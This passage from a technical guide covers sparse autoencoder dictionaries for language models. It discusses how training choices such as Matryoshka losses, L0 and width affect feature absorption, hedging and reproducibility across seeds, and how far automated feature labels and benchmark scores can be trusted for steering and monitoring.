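Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m features. The full loss also has a term to revive features that never fire. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the total number of features was 65,536, and the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose a "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 features and a "short" feature comes later. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on the word "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features lacks the first-letter information, and the loss rises. Training therefore favors keeping the more general feature active.

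The results at an L0 of 40 were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Unexplained variance | 28% | 30% |

Matryoshka dictionaries improved or held steady on most tests as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse. Training took about 50% longer with five nested groups.

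Matryoshka training doesn't solve another problem, feature hedging, and can make it worse. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated concepts. If it has a feature for one concept but none for a correlated one, it can reduce its average error by blending some of the missing concept into the feature it has. In their simplest test, an SAE with one feature was trained on data containing two concepts, the rarer of which occurred only with the more common one. The feature's cosine similarity with the rarer concept was about a quarter of its similarity with the common one.

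They also showed this in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on it, added one more and continued training. The new feature came to represent CSS scripts (code that sets the appearance of web pages). The existing feature that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to such scripts. Before the addition, steering with the "rel" feature would also have pushed the model toward CSS.

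Hedging fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero. The first group in a Matryoshka dictionary is in effect a narrow dictionary, so hedging is worse there. The *Feature Hedging* experiments reduced this hedging by giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, though some absorption and hedging remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee the same features across sparsity levels or runs.

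The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, unlike the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs, so they probably have lower absorption rates than Chanin and colleagues measured on the older release. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

### Too low an L0 mixes concepts

If L0 is too low, features can blend concepts even when the dictionary is wide enough for all of them.

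Suppose concepts A and B are orthogonal directions of length 1, and B occurs only with A. The activation is then either A or A + B. The dictionary has two features but can use only one per token.

| Activation | Output with features A and B | Squared error | Output with features A and (A + B)/√2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| A + B | A | 1 | A + B | 0 |

In the mixed dictionary, the activation A scores 1 on the A feature and about 0.71 on the mixed feature, so TopK keeps the A feature. The activation A + B scores 1 on the A feature and √2 (about 1.41) on the mixed feature, so TopK keeps the mixed feature, and √2 × (A + B)/√2 = A + B. Both activations are reconstructed exactly, so training pushes toward this dictionary rather than the one with a separate feature for each concept.

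The mixed feature detects B perfectly because it fires exactly when B is present, and a person who reads its top passages will label it "B". But its direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with B, and the same with A, so steering with it adds equal amounts of both. The A feature has the right direction but does not fire when B occurs, so a monitor for A misses those tokens. If the dictionary could use two features per token, separate features for A and B would also reconstruct perfectly, so reconstruction error would not favor the mixture.

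*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves a more general version for a simplified SAE with orthogonal concepts. If some inputs contain more concepts than the number of features the SAE may use per input, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training that starts there will move away from it.

Concepts that rarely occur together also cause problems. In a toy model with five concepts, features picked up a negative amount of a concept that tended to be absent when they were active. The researchers give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains some negative "Harry Potter". Steering with it would push the model away from Harry Potter, and the negative of a direction is not guaranteed to represent anything in the model.

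In a larger toy model with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A user who picks the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given L0 may therefore pick the one with worse features.

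### The L0 of published dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, at a range of L0 values. They tested how well a few features could classify text on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is 200 to 250. Most of the published SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

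Those SAEs can still be useful, since F1 scores at layer 12 varied only from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 across the whole range of L0. The best L0 also depends on width. In the toy model, an SAE with room for only 25 of the 50 concepts did best at an L0 of about 7.6, compared with 11 for one with room for all 50. So an L0 of 200 may be too high for a dictionary with 16K features and too low for one with 256K.

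The best L0 was lower in the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope. Chanin and colleagues got the best F1 from single features at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best value varied by letter. One likely reason is that these tests used one feature, while the other tests combined up to 16. A classifier with several features can use some to cancel false positives from others.

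To detect a poor L0 without labelled data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs of features i and j

Mixing the same concept into many features makes their directions more alike, which raises c_dec. In the two-concept example, c_dec is 0 for the separate features and 0.71 for the mixed dictionary. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. In the language models, it rose sharply when L0 was too low, and classification performance peaked at an L0 just above the one where the rise began.

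A borrower can calculate c_dec from the downloaded file without running the model. A dictionary with 256K features has about 34 billion feature pairs, but a random sample is enough. Unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would have a c_dec of about 0.017. The borrower should compare only dictionaries for the same layer and of the same width and design. If the sparsest one has a much higher c_dec than the others, that is a reason to avoid it.

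The measure is less useful for choosing among the remaining dictionaries. Some curves were nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong.

### Too high an L0

An L0 that is too high also produces features that mix concepts. In the toy model with 11 active concepts, an SAE with an L0 of 18 learned many concepts correctly, but its other features were mixtures. An L0 of 5 was more damaging because it spoiled every feature.

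In Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some features cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. This may be why JumpReLU SAEs did much better at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the same threshold to every feature. A high L0 is therefore less risky with Google's JumpReLU SAEs than with Qwen's TopK SAEs.

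In the first-letter tests, features from dictionaries with a high L0 had high recall and low precision, and features from dictionaries with a low L0 had the reverse. A monitor that uses features from a high-L0 dictionary is therefore more likely to raise false alarms.

### Google's recommendation

For most people who want features connected to a model's behaviour, including for steering, the Gemma Scope 2 team recommends a residual-stream dictionary with 262,144 features (listed here as 256K) and an L0 of 30 to 60. The team adds that the 16K and 64K widths may also be useful. Only four layers of each model have dictionaries in that L0 range.

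The published evidence supports the choice of width better than the choice of L0. McDougall and colleagues report that in Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and higher L0 values improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. By those measures, an L0 of 150 would be at least as good as 50, though neither measure tests steering or monitoring. A lower L0 leaves fewer active features to read on each token, which is a fair reason to prefer it for exploring a model by hand.

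For steering, L0 seems to matter less than the choice of feature. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries at one layer and found that neither L0 nor unexplained variance consistently predicted how well steering balanced safety against usefulness. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steered an image model and found that accuracy changed by less than one percentage point across a fourfold range of widths and an eightfold range of sparsity, though this is only indirect evidence about language models.

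Two other studies of steering disagree about L0. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) covered 90 SAEs with 16K features and L0 values from about 50 to 820. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), it found a link between interpretable features and useful steering, which was strongest for JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. In their own tests on Gemma 2, Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and found signs that Gemma Scope dictionaries with either low or high L0 could steer the model. A low L0 may help users who pick features by reading their labels, and matter less to those who have labelled examples. The recommended setting is therefore a reasonable starting point for steering, but there is little evidence that it is the best.

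For monitoring, by contrast, the evidence favours a smaller width and a higher L0. Chanin and colleagues found the most absorption in wide SAEs with a low L0, and absorption lowers recall. Matryoshka training should reduce absorption in Gemma Scope 2, but whatever remains matters more for monitoring. The classification results in *Sparse but Wrong* also favour a higher L0, at least for monitors that combine several features.

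No study has compared these options for both jobs on the same dictionaries. Until one does, these are sensible starting points for Gemma Scope 2:

| Job | Start with | Check for |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with a specific concept | 256K, L0 50 | A direction that also contains the broader concept |
| Steer with a broad concept | 16K or 64K, L0 50 or 150 | Related concepts blended into the direction |
| Monitor a specific concept | 256K, L0 150 | Variants that activate a different feature |
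| Monitor a broad concept | 16K or 64K, L0 150 | Missed subtypes and false alarms |

### Repeating a finding at two widths and two L0 values

A result from one dictionary may depend on the dictionary's width or L0. The simplest way to find out is to repeat the work in four dictionaries, one for each combination of two widths and two L0 values.

1. **Choose the four dictionaries.** They should come from the same release and cover the same layer, site and model version. For the residual stream at the four best-covered layers of a Gemma 3 model, 16K and 256K with L0 targets of 50 and 150 are a good set. Other layers offer 16K and 256K with targets of 10 and 100, but a failure at 10 says little about the finding, because such a low L0 may damage many features.

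2. **Search each dictionary afresh.** Use the same labelled examples and the same selection rule each time. Feature numbers don't carry over between dictionaries, and published labels may describe the same concept in different words. Allow the rule to select several features, since a concept with one feature at 16K may have several at 256K.

3. **Repeat the actual task.** For a monitor, measure precision and recall on examples that played no part in the search. For steering, measure the intended change in behaviour and the side effects. Record the decoder cosines between the selected features too, but don't require a fixed value.

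4. **Look at where the result fails.**

| Result fails | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the larger width | Splitting or absorption | Add the narrower features that fire on the missed examples |
| Only at the smaller width | No separate feature, or one blended with related concepts | Use the wider dictionary |
| Only at the lower L0 | Mixed concepts or absorption | Use the higher L0, and compare c_dec |
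| Only at the higher L0 | Features firing too readily | Raise the monitor's threshold, or use the lower L0 |
| In three of the four | A feature peculiar to one dictionary | Treat the finding as unconfirmed |

Suppose a monitor that detects requests for medical advice has a recall of 82% at a width of 16K and an L0 of 50, and 85% at the same width and an L0 of 150. At a width of 256K, its recall is 81% at an L0 of 150 but only 60% at an L0 of 50. Recall is lowest where the dictionary is both wide and sparse, which suggests absorption. The user can then read the missed requests and see which features fire on them. If many concern drug doses and a "dosage" feature fires on those, adding it to the monitor may recover most of the lost recall.

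Not every release allows the full test, which varies both width and L0. Llama Scope has two widths but only one L0, so users can vary only the width. If a release has only one width for a model, users can still vary L0.

The four dictionaries also come from separate training runs, so if one fails, the cause may be the seed rather than the width or L0. Even when all four agree, they may all lack a concept that was rare in their training text, because they learned from the same kind of text. If the user keeps the one that scored best, its score will be slightly too high, so the final measurement needs fresh examples.

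## Testing whether another training run would find the same features

Two dictionaries can differ even if they share the same model, training text, width and L0, because the loss has many local minima and different seeds can lead to different ones. A feature that only one run finds may still be useful, but it is weak evidence about how the model works. It may also have no counterpart in the next version of the dictionary, which matters to anyone who has built a monitor on that feature.

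### Pairing up the features of two runs

Feature numbers don't carry over between runs, so researchers pair the features up before comparing them, usually by decoder cosine. Suppose one run has features P and Q, another has X and Y, and the cosines are:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Suppose one training run finds features P and Q, and another finds X and Y. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature from the first run with the most similar feature from the second, even if that feature is already matched. Here it matches both P and Q to X, with an average cosine similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, which here pairs P with X and Q with Y and lowers the average to 0.625.

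The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is this one-to-one average, taken over all M features and with the sign of each cosine ignored:

PW-MCC = (1/M) × max over pairings π of Σ |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

Ignoring the sign makes two opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though they aren't interchangeable in an SAE whose activations can't be negative.

The other common score is the share of features whose cosine similarity with their match reaches some threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, both P and Q pass with nearest-neighbour matching, but only P passes with one-to-one matching. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are also far from identical. Because 0.7² is 0.49, about half of each one's squared length lies outside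 the other's direction.

In real dictionaries, one-to-one matching and nearest-neighbour matching mostly pick the same partners, so the choice between them depends largely on time and memory. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, one-to-one matching of two dictionaries with 131K features took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. Anyone checking a handful of features can use nearest neighbours.

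### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

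With 131K-feature autoencoders trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. With 32,768-feature autoencoders trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, they shared 42%. The EleutherAI post gives 53% for what looks like an earlier stage of the same Pythia experiment, so differences of about ten points between studies may not mean much.

Wider dictionaries and those with a higher K (the number of features active per token) shared a smaller proportion of their features across training runs. Longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared a larger proportion of their features than TopK SAEs did.

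Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of one run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell more slowly as more runs were added, and a power law that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature. One unmatched feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The feature assigned to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on stray characters inside longer words.

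Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistent features are achievable. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. They also found the reverse ranking of designs, with standard ReLU SAEs scoring only 0.47 and 0.57. The two Pythia experiments differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TopK result | 42% of features shared | PW-MCC of 0.82 |
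| What the score measures | Share passing a threshold on both encoder and decoder | Average decoder cosine |
| Site | MLP, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Sparsity | Not chosen for agreement | The setting with the highest PW-MCC |

The choice of score accounts for part of the gap. If 42% of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.35, the average is 0.60, which sounds much better than 42%. But the dictionaries Song and colleagues trained were also more alike. Of 16,383 matched pairs from their Pythia TopK SAEs, they report that 83% had a cosine above 0.58.

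Paulo and Belrose found that narrower dictionaries and a K of 20, the lowest value they tried, both push in that direction. The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect. Nobody has varied the site, width and sparsity together to measure how much each contributes.

The disagreement over TopK and ReLU is harder to settle. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that both studies randomised the starting weights and kept the order of the text fixed, so the kind of randomness doesn't explain the disagreement. They pass on a suggestion from Paulo and Belrose that dead features may be part of the explanation. A feature that never fires learns nothing, and its direction won't match anything in another run. If 60% of features are live with an average cosine of 0.9, and the rest are dead with an average of 0.1, the overall average is only 0.58. Song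 and colleagues found that their standard SAEs had more features that rarely fire, and that these lowered the score.

Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean the features are wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 known concepts. With 160 features, the SAEs recovered the concepts almost perfectly (an average cosine similarity of 0.95), but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. A dictionary with spare capacity has several acceptable features for each concept, and each run learns a different selection.

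### What theory guarantees

Mathematicians have studied when a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one solution apart from the order and scale of its features. Song and colleagues rely on a classical theorem about this. Its main requirement, the spark condition, is that no two different lists of activations with at most K active features produce the same output:

D f = D f′ implies f = f′

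Here D is the matrix of decoder directions. Two dictionaries must contain the same features if both satisfy this condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, using at most K features per activation.

In practice, training comes nowhere near meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires K × C(M, K)² activations, where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K features out of M. For the Pythia dictionaries, with M = 16,384 and K = 20, that is more than 10¹³³, while training used 5 × 10⁸ tokens. Real SAEs also leave some of the variance unexplained. The theorem gives a reason to hope that TopK runs will agree, but only measurement can show whether particular runs do.

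A monitor would need more than a perfectly reproducible set of directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two SAEs with the same decoder directions and equally good reconstructions can still activate different features on the same input. In the paper's experiments, two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and K = 40, had an average decoder cosine of 0.81 after matching. But the intersection ratio of the features active on a token, which Galichin and colleagues also measured for base and instruct models, was only 0.40. At that ratio, the two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features.

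### Reappearance in 96 runs

An average over a whole dictionary doesn't tell users whether their own feature is one of the reproducible ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, K = 64 and 1 billion tokens, and again changed only the starting weights. A feature's reappearance probability is

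p = (other runs containing a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) / (number of other runs)

A feature's score, p, is the share of the 95 other runs in which it was found, so a feature found in 93 of them scores 0.98. A feature counts as stable if p is at least 0.95 (at least 91 runs) and unstable if p is at most 0.05 (at most 4 runs). About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

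Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the count for several SAE designs, which bears on the dispute about ReLU:

| Design | L0 | Unexplained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 16.7% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 13.8% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 9.8% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 9.8% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

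This supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking, but the ReLU SAE reconstructs the activations much worse at a similar L0. JumpReLU looks like the better compromise. At 9.8% unexplained variance, it has about a third as many unstable features as TopK. That is mildly encouraging for users of Google's releases and less so for users of Qwen-Scope. In Song and colleagues' tests, however, JumpReLU SAEs agreed less across training runs than TopK SAEs did, especially on Pythia.

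Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable features and random groups of unstable features from the reconstructions. They removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for those features activating more weakly and less often. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstructions and the model's next-token predictions far more.

The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling instead of meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically written descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable features' descriptions and 32% of the stable features'. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

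### Different features that span the same space

Unstable features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run, taken together, occupied nearly the same part of the activation space as those of another. An example with three dimensions shows how this is possible. Suppose two runs learn these directions:

- run 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- run 2: (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

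Each run has three directions at right angles to each other, and either set can express any vector in the space. But the highest cosine between a direction in run 1 and one in run 2 is 2/3, so by the 0.7 rule the runs share no features.

To test whether SAE training behaves like this, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The free directions reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane itself. This shows one way unstable features could arise, but the researchers do not claim that it explains all of them in real models.

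The result is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a borrowed dictionary captures most of what the model uses, because another training run would probably have captured much the same information.

The finding that unstable features matter little on average is much less reassuring for someone who relies on one rare feature. A rare feature barely affects average scores, whether it is an accident of one run or accurately detects refusals, so the finding can't show that a particular rare feature doesn't matter. A reproducible subspace also doesn't help much with a monitor that reads a single feature's activation, because another run may spread the same information over several features with different triggers.

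Rare features are also the least repeatable. Song and colleagues grouped their matched Pythia features by how often they fired:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The refusal feature in the earlier example fires once per million tokens, so it would belong in the top row. Values in that row vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some rare features do recur, and a user has to test a particular feature to find out whether it does.

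### Whether the counterpart does the same job

Two features can have the same direction but activate on different inputs. Li (2026) tested whether matched features are interchangeable in use in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. The experiments were on vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, not on language models. They used two common encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

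Li removed a feature's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the encoder's output changed. After doing the same with the feature's match from another seed, Li compared the two changes:

output error = Σ ‖change from match − change from original‖² / Σ ‖change from original‖²

A pair passes if this is at most 0.25. The share of matched pairs that passed varied greatly:

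| Encoder and layer | Width | Pairs that pass | Among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the other SAE had random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to a lenient test. In these three settings, every pair that passed had both cosines at or above the usual threshold of 0.7, but some pairs that met the threshold failed.

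A calculation at the edited layer explains why. On each token, the original feature contributes its activation z times its direction d, and the match contributes z′d′. Expanding the squared difference between these contributions, adding it up over all tokens and dividing by the size of the original gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, and ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, which is high when they fire on the same tokens with similar relative strength. The ratio r is the overall size of the match's activations divided by the overall size of the original's.

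With r = 1 and c = 0.95, a pair with ρ = 0.95 has an error of 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20 and passes. Lowering ρ to 0.6 raises the error to 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.86, so the pair fails badly even though its directions are just as close.

The formula also shows that the 0.7 threshold is lenient. For fixed c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass at the edited layer only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fail even if they fire on exactly the same tokens.

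This layer error predicted the result of the full test well. In each setting, it was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. The layer error can still miss differences that arise later in the network. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

Li also tried to replace a feature with a combination of features from the other run. Even a weighted sum of all the other SAE's contributions rescued at most 11 of the low-cosine pairs in any setting. This limits the usefulness of the reproducible subspaces, because although other features may span the missing direction, their activations also have to vary together in the right way, and here they seldom did.

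It is unknown how far these percentages apply to language models. The SAEs were small, and each was trained on only 4,000 images. Those for DINOv2's layer 6 had an L0 of 552, which makes them far denser than most published dictionaries. The formula doesn't depend on the kind of model, so a user can apply it to any pair of dictionaries for the same layer.

### Training methods that increase agreement

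Only the people who train a dictionary can apply most remedies, but a borrower may meet releases that advertise them.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear across runs. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far more stable features. This method requires several full training runs.

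Weight regularisation, a penalty on large weights, takes much less compute. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added one to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The proportion of live features shared across runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the features died, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 at K = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

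The success rate of steering also rose, from 6.3% to 13.0%. Jedryszek and Crook tested only features for which they could generate a valid description, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularised SAE had none. Counting those as failures would reduce the regularised SAE's success rate from 13.0% to 8.0%.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that in ordinary SAEs, the inner product of a feature's encoder row and decoder direction tends to be close to either 1 or 0. They rewrote the encoder so that this inner product equals 1 for every feature. The resulting SAEs learned more similar features across seeds on Gemma 2 2B, had almost no dead features and usually reconstructed activations better, with no extra setting to tune. The method has been tested on only two model families so far.

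Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), described in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), has no encoder. It finds the best sparse combination of features for each activation by solving an optimisation problem. Across four small vision and language models, matched features had an average decoder cosine of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure. Without an encoder, a monitor would have to solve the optimisation problem for every token.

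### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs for vision models in *Archetypal SAE*. Each decoder direction has to equal, or lie close to, a weighted average of the cluster centres that the k-means algorithm finds in the activations. The paper reports that separate runs then end with much more similar dictionaries, but this benefit may come from the way researchers measured it.

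In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung object that these runs also begin with identical dictionaries, because every run starts from the same cluster centres. Agreement after training may only mean that the dictionaries have not moved far.

They tested this by removing the constraint and keeping the shared start. The distances below are averages of 1 minus the cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower means more alike:

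| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Runs of an ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed better than runs of the archetypal SAE. When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts, the runs moved closer together, but more slowly than runs of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the distance from a feature to its nearest counterpart in another run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

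They also found that a large mean activation inflates the cosines between cluster centres, because every centre contains that mean. On Pythia, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean and 0.002 afterwards. The original paper describes standardising the data, which would remove this effect, but according to the critique, the paper's public code doesn't do this.

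The evidence supports the critics in the settings tested, but those settings are narrow. They cover only pictures of rabbits for DINOv2 and one layer of a small language model, with no hyperparameter search. The critique also leaves open whether tying features to real data has other advantages, such as making them easier to interpret.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar features in two of those dictionaries may therefore be partly due to the shared seed. This weakens the four-dictionary test for that release, particularly when two dictionaries have the same width and differ only in L0.

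### Testing a feature from a single download

The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 allow the most direct test. They are available for only one combination of width and L0. If a project can use that combination, the seeds alone are reason to choose it, unless it performs clearly worse on the task.

Suppose a monitor depends on a feature for drug doses. For each extra seed, the user finds the feature with the highest decoder cosine, runs the same medical text through both dictionaries, and computes c, r and ρ. The text needs plenty of doses, because a rare feature may not fire at all in a general sample. The results for two seeds might be:

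| | c | r | ρ | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Seed 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The feature has a good counterpart in seed 2. Its counterpart in seed 3 has nearly the same direction but fires on noticeably different tokens. Both results are somewhat reassuring for someone who only wants to steer with the direction, since steering doesn't use the encoder. Someone building a monitor should read the passages on which the two features disagree, because one of them may miss a whole class of doses.

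Training with a few different seeds can show that a feature is unstable more easily than it can confirm that one is stable, because a feature that reappears in only half of all runs still has a one-in-eight chance of reappearing in all three runs of a three-run test.

Most releases don't include dictionaries trained with different random seeds. A substitute is a dictionary that another team trained on the same model and layer, or one from the same release with a different width or L0. A close match is encouraging because training found the feature again despite the different settings. If there is no match, the result is ambiguous, since the settings or the training text could be the cause instead of the seed.

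The inner product of a feature's encoder row and decoder direction takes one line of code to compute from the downloaded file. In Brzozowski and Chung's data, it had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely the feature matched one in another SAE. A value near zero is a reason to distrust the feature, but a value near 1 doesn't prove that the feature would recur. A very low firing rate, or a label that describes a fragment of spelling, is also a reason to examine the feature more closely.

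If the model is small, the user can train another dictionary and look for the borrowed feature in it. Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens per run, a fraction of what the large releases needed. Ideally, the user trains two new dictionaries on the same text with different seeds and checks both. If the feature appears in neither, the training text may be the reason.

A feature that fails these tests can still work as a detector if it does well on labelled examples. Its user should treat it as specific to that one trained dictionary and keep the examples, expecting to need them for a new search if the dictionary changes. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe avoids most of this problem. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on its weights has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so the random seed makes almost no difference.

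## Judging published feature labels and benchmark scores

People often find a borrowed feature by searching published labels for a word such as "deception". Language models wrote most of these labels, because a dictionary has too many features for people to label. Many releases also include benchmark scores for the dictionary as a whole. Both help narrow the search, but experiments with random networks and random features show that good labels and scores are easy to get.

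### How a language model labels a feature

The procedure in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, is typical. As Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it works like this:

1. Software runs up to 2 million tokens of text through the model and records where the feature fires.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages with the highest activations and writes a short description.
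3. Another language model, the scorer, reads the description and some held-out passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
4. The label's score is the agreement between these predictions and the real activations.

SAEBench does this for 1,000 randomly chosen features and reports the average.

Label scores from different sources are comparable only if the sources used the same procedure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed the explainer up to 15 passages per feature. They tested the scorer on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also showed the explainer passages that activated the feature more weakly or not at all. Their scorer estimated the strength of each activation,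 and the score was the rank correlation with the true strengths, so guessing gives about 0.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the feature is hard to interpret or that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that the usual method doesn't separate the two.

### What a label inherits

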